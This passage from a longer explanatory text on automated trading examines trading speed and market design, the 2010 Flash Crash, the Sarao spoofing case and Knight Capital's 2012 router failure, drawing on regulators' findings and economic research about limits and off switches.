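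Much of this work happens before trading starts, when market makers test quoting strategies in simulators. Noble and colleagues found that a common type of simulator spreads events out too evenly and leaves out the bursts that occur when many traders react to the same signal, so it overestimates how often a fast strategy's orders will succeed. Their own version makes some orders fail when a competing event follows too closely.

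During the day, supervisors can watch totals such as profit, holdings and the number of orders sent, and stop a program if something looks wrong. Suppose a faulty program sends a thousand orders a second, each buying 100 shares at $40. If its supervisor takes ten seconds to notice and stop it, the firm will have bought a million shares for $40 million. An automatic limit of 5,000 shares would have stopped the program after 50 orders, within a twentieth of a second.

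Firms therefore have to rely mainly on the limits and use the off switch as a last resort. But checking a limit takes time, so a firm competing on speed has a reason to keep its checks to a minimum. Automated Trading Desk had kept its checks to a minimum before a programming error that took 52 seconds to stop. Knight Capital's staff took far longer to stop their router in 2012. Switching off a program also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought and removes its quotes from the market.

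In fast trading, a person can override the program as a whole but almost never an individual order.

### Faster prices

Supporters of fast trading argue that it makes prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) found that prices start responding to surprises in economic news within a tenth of a second and finish adjusting within five seconds. In the main S&P 500 fund, trading in the direction of the surprise earned an average of only $19,000 per announcement, shared among everyone who did it.

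An investor who trades a few seconds after an announcement therefore gets a price that already reflects the news. This benefits investors, but it does not show that they also gain when one machine beats another by ten microseconds. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the decline in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when machines were replacing people and before firms raced over microseconds. New rules and smaller price steps also lowered costs in those years, so the timing suggests, but does not prove, that automation contributed to the decline. A person can favor automated trading and still think that the later race added little.

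### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A single firm can't escape the prisoner's dilemma, but an exchange can reduce the reward for speed for everybody, for example with a speed bump, a short deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. During that delay, IEX's own computer can reprice orders that automatically follow the best price in the market, so faster traders can't exploit the old price. An ordinary limit order gets less protection, because a request to cancel it goes through the same delay.

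Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that trade against a quote, so that market makers have time to cancel. The SEC rejected such a plan from Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020. Foucault and colleagues' model of Nasdaq gives one reason for caution, because dealers with more protection against trades at stale prices may follow the news less closely, and spreads may even widen.

*Libra* (2019) describes a change to the matching process that lets slower traders compete on equal terms with slightly faster ones. Its designers tested it on a live currency exchange with hundreds of trading firms. The change mainly affected firms that took part in more than 1,000 races a week, and seemed to affect those that entered races only by coincidence less. A working exchange can therefore reduce the advantage of speed without greatly affecting everyone else. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency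 Races* (2025) examines another approach on blockchains, where traders can bid for the right to go first instead of paying for speed.

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then execute all the trades at one price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer to sell the fund at $400.00. If it didn't, the snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price close to $400.05 and leave them with almost no profit. Being a microsecond faster would help only if a message would otherwise arrive after the interval ended.

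In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also predicted that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be available at each auction and computers would have time to keep up. The 17 percent reduction in trading costs is a prediction too. American stock exchanges still trade continuously for most of the day, and the order protection rule has been an obstacle to change. An exchange that held orders for a tenth of a second would probably lose the rule's protection for its quotes. If the SEC rescinds the rule, this obstacle will disappear.

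A tenth of a second is still only about half the time a person needs to press a button. The auctions would have to be several seconds apart for someone to read and approve each order, and investors would bear the risk of price changes while they waited. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

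## Execution algorithms and the Flash Crash of 2010

A pension fund selling 20,000 shares has to trade with firms that compete to react within microseconds. If these firms' programs detect the sale, the firms can lower their bids before the fund has finished. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms to spread their orders over minutes or hours. On May 6, 2010, one of these algorithms started selling $4.1 billion of index futures, and 13 minutes later American stock prices were collapsing. Most had recovered within half an hour, which is why people call the episode the Flash Crash.

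### Slicing a large order

At any moment, an order book holds only a small part of the day's orders. The invented order book for the manufacturer's stock had bids for 3,000 shares, but new bids arrive as other investors decide to buy and market makers replace the quotes they have traded on. A fund that waits for new bids can sell 20,000 shares without emptying the order book.

Waiting reduces the cost but doesn't remove it. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, describe a common rule of thumb called the square-root model:

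price change = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

If 500,000 of the manufacturer's shares trade each day, the fund's order is 4 percent of daily volume. If the price typically moves 2 percent a day, the formula predicts that the order will move it by 0.4 percent, or 16 cents on a $40 share.

The simplest method is to sell the order in equal pieces at equal intervals. The fund would sell 100 shares every 90 seconds between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. But trading usually slows in the middle of the day, so the same 100 shares make up a larger part of it. Other programs can also easily spot such a regular pattern. A second method follows the volume expected at each time of day, based on trading patterns from previous days. A third sells a fixed percentage of actual volume, so it speeds up and slows down with the market.

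In this invented example, bad news at 1 p.m. brings much heavier trading than expected.

| Hour | Expected volume | Actual volume | Equal slices | Following expected volume | 5 percent of actual volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 11 to 12 | 70,000 | 60,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| 12 to 1 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 70,000 | 160,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 8,000 |
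| 2 to 3 | 110,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 2,000 |

The third method sells 8,000 shares in the hour after the news and finishes at about 2:12. That works well if the extra volume comes from investors who want to buy, and badly if it comes from other sellers and from traders passing the same shares around. None of the three methods takes account of the price unless somebody adds a limit.

### Trading off impact and risk

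Around 2000, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss turned the choice of speed into an optimization problem. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to random price movements for longer. Their method chooses the schedule that minimizes

E(C) + λ × Var(C)

C is the cost of the sale compared with selling every share at the starting price. E(C) is its average, Var(C) is its variance, and λ measures how strongly the seller dislikes risk. In a simple version, this becomes

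η × (sum of n²) + λσ² × (sum of x²)

where n is the number of shares sold in each period and x is the number still unsold after it. σ is the volatility per period, and η measures how much faster selling lowers the price. The formula leaves out any lasting effect on the price, which costs about the same on every schedule.

Suppose selling 10,000 shares in an hour lowers the average price by 10 cents, selling 20,000 lowers it by 20 cents, and the price typically moves 40 cents an hour. Each batch sells at the start of its hour, and λ is 0.00002.

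| Shares sold each hour | Average cost | Standard deviation | Cost plus risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 10,000, 10,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,320 |
| 5,000, 5,000, 5,000, 5,000 | $1,000 | $7,480 | $2,120 |
| 8,000, 6,000, 4,000, 2,000 | $1,200 | $5,430 | $1,790 |

The last schedule sells more at the start, which reduces the risk by more than a quarter but costs $200 more on average than equal slices. A seller who didn't care about risk would set λ to zero and choose equal slices.

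The answer is only as good as the estimate of η. If buyers leave during the sale, each batch pushes the price down further than planned, and it may be best to slow down or stop.

### Nine percent of volume

The seller on May 6 was a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed. It wanted to protect stocks it owned by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts. The E-mini is an S&P 500 future that trades only electronically at the CME. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon.

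The company could have arranged a block trade, given the order to a broker or managed it manually, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Instead, it used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. So people were not too slow to do the job. The official investigation found that the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, combining manual trading with several algorithms that took price and time into account.

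Selling 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of volume requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts. How long that takes depends entirely on how busy the market is.

| Total contracts traded per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|
| 5,900 (average of the previous three days) | 141 minutes |
| 10,000 | 83 minutes |
| 41,700 | 20 minutes |

The sale lasted from 2:32 to 2:51 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation.

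Volume can mislead an algorithm like this because the same contract can trade many times. Suppose a fast trader buys a contract from the algorithm and sells it to a second fast trader, who sells it to a third. Volume has gone up by three contracts, but the algorithm has sold only one, and nobody has bought it to keep.

Those resales also make the algorithm sell faster. Imagine that other people's ordinary trading comes to 9,100 contracts a minute, and that fast traders resell each contract from the algorithm k times. Total volume per minute, V, then settles where

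V = 9,100 + 0.09 × V × (1 + k)

| Resales per contract (k) | Total volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 900 | 83 minutes |
| 3 | 14,200 | 1,280 | 59 minutes |
| 5 | 19,800 | 1,780 | 42 minutes |
| 8 | 47,900 | 4,310 | 17 minutes |

If each contract is resold more than about ten times, volume never levels off and the algorithm keeps selling faster. The number of investors who want to hold the contracts is the same in every row.

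### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Stocks were already falling that day. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro (2010) told a Senate committee that the Dow was down 161 points by 2:00, amid worries about Greece's finances, an election in Britain and an upcoming jobs report.

The official account comes from the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. They issued their main findings in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Berman's figures cover all the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book.

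| Time | Contracts that buyers were waiting to buy |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Fewer than 50,000 |
| 2:40 | 15,000 |
| About 2:45 | About 1,000 |

The bids that disappeared were further down the order book, so traders watching the best prices would have missed much of this decline. The number of contracts on offer within about 0.1 percent of the current price was stable for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed narrow even as prices dropped.

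At first, high-frequency firms bought some of the contracts that the algorithm sold, reaching a net holding of about 3,300. Then they began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price of the future fell about 3 percent. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold stocks, as they had in 1987, which spread the selling to the stock market. SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, also fell about 3 percent.

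With few other buyers left, the high-frequency firms traded rapidly with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If all 27,000 counted toward volume, the algorithm's rule required it to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

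At 2:45:28, the CME's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause guards against chains of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level or buy once it rises to one. If the order book is thin, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The E-mini's limit for such a move was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent.

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. Programs had plenty of time to send new bids, but a person could do little more than notice that trading had stopped. An auction then set a new opening price.

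*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini fell 5.1 percent between 2:32 and 2:45, then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were recovering.

A person watching the whole sale had 13 minutes to lower the 9 percent target or stop the program, and an automatic price limit could have done the same. A seller can usually correct an execution mistake by adjusting the remaining pieces of the sale, but the algorithm had no rule for doing so when the price fell.

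### Trades at a penny

As the futures contract recovered, hundreds of individual stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like stocks) went into a second collapse. Investigators interviewed the firms that had stopped trading, and Berman says many had reached limits on their losses, holdings or system capacity. They also couldn't tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was wrong. They couldn't trade safely on wrong data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were real.

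Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they left some stocks with almost no buyers. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest American companies, was down 23 percent at one point, and Berman estimated that $25 million would have bought all the shares that changed hands at its low. Yet the stock kept falling until it was down 36 percent. It then rose more than 25 percent in five minutes.

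Other stocks traded at absurd prices because of placeholder quotes, also called stub quotes. Some market makers had to display a bid and an offer, but didn't have to keep them near the market price. A firm that didn't want to trade could therefore bid one cent and offer to sell at $100,000. Nobody expected trades at these prices, because better quotes were normally available.

In the invented order book for the manufacturer's stock, the bids cover 3,000 shares, the lowest at $39.00. If a market maker also has a placeholder bid for 100 shares at one cent, a market order to sell 3,100 shares gets ordinary prices for the first 3,000 and one dollar in total for the last 100. A limit order to sell at $39.00 or better would have left those 100 shares unsold. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which typically become market orders once the price drops to a set level, so they were selling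 at any price just as the real bids disappeared.

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes an account in which shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Buyers faced extremely high prices when the real offers disappeared. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee mentions a trade in the auction house Sotheby's at $100,000 a share.

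Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later canceled such trades in 286 securities, according to the SEC.

### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency firms for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested this claim using confidential CFTC records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. The records identified both accounts in each trade and which one had traded against an order already in the book.

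The economists sorted the accounts by their behavior. Intermediaries bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small compared with their trading volume. The economists classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers, although nobody in the E-mini had a duty to make a market. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers ended a day with their holdings up or down by at least 15 percent of their trading volume. The "opportunistic" group included arbitrageurs.

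| Type of account | Accounts on May 6 | Share of volume, May 3–5 | Share of volume, May 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

On all four days, the combined net holdings of the high-frequency traders and market makers stayed below 6,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb an order to sell 75,000, however willing they were to trade. Similarly, the specialists in 1987 could have bought only a fraction of what portfolio insurers had to sell under their formulas.

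While the price was falling, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The algorithm sold about the same number, 35,000, in that period, which is good evidence that its order mattered. But others were selling heavily too. The algorithm averaged about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause, while fundamental sellers as a group sold 10,000 to 20,000 a minute around the bottom. Opportunistic traders, who could buy futures and sell stocks at the same time, bought most of the contracts that fundamental buyers didn't.

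Kirilenko and colleagues compared holdings and prices second by second. In normal trading, the high-frequency accounts together bought about 31 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, than in a second when it didn't move, and they sold when it fell. The economists found no significant change in this pattern while prices were collapsing. The collapse lasted less than 14 minutes, so their estimate of the change is imprecise. Its margin of error allows for the 31-contract figure to have fallen by about 13 or risen by about 15.

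The market makers did change their behavior during the collapse. They normally bought as the price fell, but this tendency almost disappeared, and they tended to sell one second after a drop.

The high-frequency traders could still have made the crash worse by behaving as usual. On the three previous days, they made 34 percent of all aggressive sales (sales to bids already in the book), but 55 percent of those among the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. This pattern is consistent with sniping stale quotes, which affects prices only briefly on a calm day. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by selling ahead of slower traders. The published article omits this claim and stays closer to what the economists measured.

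The findings cover one futures contract. In the stock market, Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms became net aggressive sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m., roughly in line with everyone else, and traded much less afterward.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted that fast traders reselling to one another could explain the crash. The volume figures offer some support for this doubt, because high-frequency traders' share of E-mini volume fell on May 6, so they can't account for most of that day's increase in volume. But they could still have dominated trading in the crucial seconds. Resales did inflate volume at the worst moment, in the 14 seconds before the pause, but that doesn't establish how much faster they made the algorithm sell overall.

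The algorithm's speed probably mattered more than the size of the order. Kyle and Obizhaeva's model predicts that a sale this large would lower prices by 0.61 percent, about an eighth of the actual fall. The model came closer for the 1987 crash, predicting a fall of 17 percent compared with the actual 32 percent. The model doesn't account for how fast a sale is or how fragile the market is, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that unusually rapid selling made the temporary fall in 2010 larger.

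### When futures and stocks came apart

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage. When arbitrage stops, as it did in 1987, someone selling E-minis can rely only on buyers in the futures market.

The economists had the large seller's trading records, in which about half the orders were market orders. This helped settle a dispute with the market data firm Nanex, which had argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for others to buy.

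By one estimate, arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY failed at about 2:44:27 and recovered at about 2:53:33. The algorithm did most of its selling in between, when the E-mini was recovering more slowly than SPY. At the widest gap, traders could have bought the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates the extra cost to the seller at $98.6 million to $229.8 million. That is 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the order's value, which is very high for a trade meant to reduce risk.

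The breakdown can't have started the fall, because the E-mini had been dropping steeply since about 2:42, but it may have worsened the last minute before the pause. Yueshen also reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash, which would help explain the second collapse. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

Aldrich and colleagues looked at how quickly SPY orders on Nasdaq responded to futures price changes in Chicago. The response normally began after 7 or 8 milliseconds, and it continued until the pause, even after the prices had diverged. A failed connection is therefore an unlikely cause of the first breakdown. The researchers suspect that arbitrageurs reached limits on their positions. Someone who keeps buying futures in Chicago and selling SPY in New Jersey has little overall risk, but the two positions are with different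 exchanges, and each can reach its own limit.

After the pause, the normal response disappeared for more than eight minutes. For about three minutes, traders paid more for SPY than for the future, at times by five index points or more. Aldrich and colleagues therefore doubt that the pause was entirely helpful. They also found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed.

Another suggested reason for the recovery is that trading programs returned after a data problem cleared. From 2:42:45, some reports of SPY trades made outside the exchanges arrived late, so old, higher prices appeared alongside current ones. The conflicting prices may have led programs to withdraw. The delay grew to 90 seconds, at which point the rules required firms to mark the trades as late.

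Berman's interviews count against this theory. Some firms had noticed delays in the public feeds, but most of the firms that supplied bids and offers used the exchanges' direct feeds. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary and say that the delays may have been a symptom of the rapid trading. The pause gave buyers a chance to return, and prices turned soon afterward, but one event isn't enough to tell whether they would have turned without it.

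Aldrich and colleagues also simulated a market in which two fast traders sell after every two-tick drop and buy after every two-tick rise. When other participants accounted for 80 percent of the turns to act, none of the 100 simulations crashed. When they accounted for 50 percent, 53 crashed, and adding selling pressure like the algorithm's raised that number to 68. The simulation shows how losing slower traders can make a market unstable. But its fast traders are programmed to chase prices, so it can't show that real firms caused the crash.

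### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade.

Sarao's program typically placed offers to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices, starting a few steps above the best offer. The program repriced the orders as the market moved, to keep them from being filled. Other traders would see 2,400 more contracts for sale and might lower their prices in response. The CFTC said that on May 6 his orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million, and for a time made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders in the book. At that point they were almost as large as all the buy orders combined.

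Terrence Hendershott, one of the economists who studied autoquote at the NYSE, analyzed the trading for the CFTC and found that imbalances in the order book affected later prices. Aldrich and colleagues ran a similar test on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, measuring how the price moved in the five seconds after the balance of buy and sell orders changed. At the price levels Sarao used, 2,400 extra sell orders were associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, while the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included May 6.

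The sell side of the order book was unusually heavy in the half hour before the crash, but it had looked similar on several days in late April and early May when no crash followed. The CFTC itself alleged that Sarao had created artificial prices on at least twelve days.

This makes it unlikely that Sarao's orders directly pushed prices down by 5 percent. It doesn't rule out a smaller role, because the test measures an average over days when there were usually plenty of buyers. His orders may have mattered more on an afternoon when most buyers had gone. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs may have been monitoring the deeper parts of the order book and may have withdrawn because of what they detected there, but argue that even then, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result.

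Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. He admitted placing orders he meant to cancel, but prosecutors did not have to prove that the crash would not have happened without him.

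## Knight Capital's router failure of 2012

On August 1, 2012, the order router at the broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody at Knight wanted these trades, whereas the algorithm that sold futures in the Flash Crash two years earlier was following its owner's instructions.

Knight accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in listed American stocks. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported that the firm was best known for handling orders from retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade. Its router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. SMARS handled at least 1 percent of American stock trading.

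The most detailed public account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### A chain of small changes

The NYSE planned to start its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors better prices, on August 1. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

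Orders could carry a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that switched Power Peg on. Knight's programmers reused this flag for the new function. That was safe only if every server had the new code, because the flag would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

| When | What happened | Why it did no harm at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers | No orders used it |
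| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop, and did not retest Power Peg | Power Peg was still out of use |
| 2012 | Programmers reused Power Peg's flag for the new function | On a server with the new code, the flag worked correctly |
| From July 27, 2012 | A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code | The NYSE program had not started |

The change in 2005 made Power Peg dangerous. When Knight was using it, a counter kept track of how many shares of each parent order had traded, and Power Peg stopped once the order was complete. A simplified version looks like this:

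```
shares_filled = 0
while shares_filled < shares_ordered:
    send a child order for 100 shares
    add the shares traded to shares_filled
```

For a customer's order of 300 shares, the loop sends three child orders and then stops, provided each one trades in full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it. In the simplified version, that change removes the last line. shares_filled then stays at zero, below 300, so the loop never ends.

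A retest would probably have exposed the problem, but Knight had not used Power Peg for two years and had no written rule requiring a retest.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. Engineers often do this so that a fault shows up on one server before it can affect the rest. This did not expose the problem at Knight because the dangerous code was the old code on the server the technician had missed, and customers could not send orders for the NYSE program until August 1. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, but the SMARS group did not.

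Knight was also working to a deadline. Regulators had approved the NYSE program only a month before it started, and the exchange had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year, according to the Fortune magazine article *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012). Time pressure might help explain why a technician missed a server and nobody noticed, but it can't explain why Knight left Power Peg in place for nine years.

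### The morning of August 1

Some customers sent orders for the new program before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. As SMARS processed them, another Knight system began e-mailing a group of employees at about 8:01. The messages mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterward to find the fault. The messages began arriving almost an hour and a half before the open, early enough to prevent the loss, but an employee who read one would still have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm had stopped using it.

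When trading began, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this information to SMARS.

The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second and almost 19,000 for each customer order. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cited two people who said the old software had multiplied trades by a thousand. The SEC's account describes a router that kept sending orders and does not mention a fixed multiple.

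The extra trading noticeably raised volume across the whole New York Stock Exchange. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, compared the exchange's volume that morning with the average for the previous seven days. It was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above in the third. It peaked at about six times the average at 9:58 and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

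Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they returned the seven servers that had been working correctly to the earlier version of the code, a common response when trouble starts soon after an update. But the earlier version still contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so the faulty loop could now run on all eight servers.

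The SEC does not say when the technicians did this. It may have been around the time volume peaked, almost half an hour after the open, but the peak could have had other causes.

### A hundred shares at a time

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others, meaning that it sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later. Each total was more than twice the matching total Knight had held at the end of June, according to the company's quarterly report (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-Q*, 2012).

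The two totals were so close that a general rise or fall in the market would have had little effect on Knight. It probably lost most of the money because its own orders moved the prices of individual stocks. Suppose the router keeps buying the manufacturer's stock as the price climbs from $40 to $44, and pays $42 on average. When the buying stops, the price drops back to $40, and Knight has lost $2 per share.

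In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Harley-Davidson fell 12 percent. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before, rose above $14.

Knight's unwanted orders distorted the prices at which other investors traded. Those who sold a stock that Knight was buying got an unusually high price, and anyone who bought it paid too much. The exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, so most of these gains and losses stood. Knight reported that the orders had not harmed its clients.

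Goldman Sachs agreed to take over Knight's unwanted long and short positions at a discount, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported. If Knight had closed the positions in the market itself, trading $6.65 billion of stock quickly would have moved prices against it again.

Knight Capital Group first estimated its loss at $440 million, but later reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. Its pre-tax earnings for all of 2011 were $187.1 million, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*).

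| | Average trade | All the unwanted trades |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 100 | More than 397 million |
| Loss | About $115 | More than $460 million |
| Time Knight took to earn that much in 2011 | About 20 seconds | About two and a half years |

Any one of these trades would have passed the tests of the stakes-first rule. Only about a hundred dollars was at stake, and Knight could have reversed the trade at a small cost. The trade was also easy to check, since another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer's order was complete. The danger was that the router could repeat the same trade millions of times without anyone's approval, which put the whole firm at risk.

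### Why nobody stopped it

Soon after the open, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The head of the NYSE later said the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes. But none of the systems that showed the problem could stop the router.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed the firm's positions after trades had taken place. It did not display the limits on those positions, so the person watching had to remember them. It sent no automatic alerts and could not block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

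The unwanted trades went into Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, counting purchases and short sales together, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

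An automatic block at $2 million would have greatly reduced Knight's losses. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and even at a tenth of that speed they would have reached the limit in about eight seconds. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of those positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. However, other positions in the account might sometimes have triggered the block and held up legitimate orders.

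Knight had checks for mistaken orders, but most came before orders reached SMARS. These could catch an error by a customer or another Knight system, but not one that began in the router. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. For example, if a 300-share order had entered and SMARS was about to send a fourth child order for 100 shares, the comparison would show an error.

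One check did keep the prices of the router's own orders within 9.5 percent of the best bid or offer in the market when SMARS received the parent order. But it did not cover orders that customers had sent before the open for the NYSE's opening auction, including the 212. Even if it had covered them, the router could have traded repeatedly within the permitted range.

Stopping the router was then up to Knight's technology staff, but the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It relied mainly on the staff to find and repair the fault during live trading. According to Bloomberg News, they searched eight sets of software before they found it. Disconnecting the router did not require diagnosing the fault, since staff did not need to know about Power Peg to see that the router was sending too many orders.

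Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were baffled, because trading firms normally had a switch that could stop a program at once. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost roughly $9 million if it had stopped the router in 52 seconds, the time the programmer at Automated Trading Desk took to stop his algorithm.

Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, told a conference that September that operational risk had become the biggest threat to trading firms as stock trading became faster and more computerized, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). Speed made this error more expensive, but the SEC's order contains no evidence that Knight had left out checks to make its router faster. Keeping a running total of shares takes very little computation, so the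 missing checks look more like an oversight than a choice to save time.

### The $7.5 million warning

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through a mistake with automated trading less than a year earlier. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to practice recovering from a disaster. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate quotes automatically.

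The firm responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These were sensible ways to prevent the same accident on the same system, but they did not address SMARS.

In one failure, a program used the wrong data, and in the other, a program failed to track its own trades. In both cases, Knight's systems kept trading when they should not have, and a limit on the firm's total exposure could have contained the error without anyone having to predict its cause. The SEC criticized Knight for not considering, after the first loss, whether it had adequate protection against mistaken orders from any of its systems.

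Earlier in 2011, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls with its business and technology staff. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not examine what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that PMON had no way to block orders. They concluded that Knight satisfied the SEC's new market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

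### The penalty and the problem of hindsight

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks where orders left the router and had no limit on its total exposure that could block orders. It also faulted Knight's procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, and the firm's reviews of its own controls.

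Some of the breaches concerned paperwork. Knight's written description of its controls at first left out one of its largest trading groups, and staff were still adding important systems to it in July 2012. The rule also required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. Joyce had signed a weaker statement, that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC accepted was an unintentional drafting error.

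Knight also broke the rules on short selling, because the router sold shares that Knight had not arranged to borrow and marked the sales incorrectly. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

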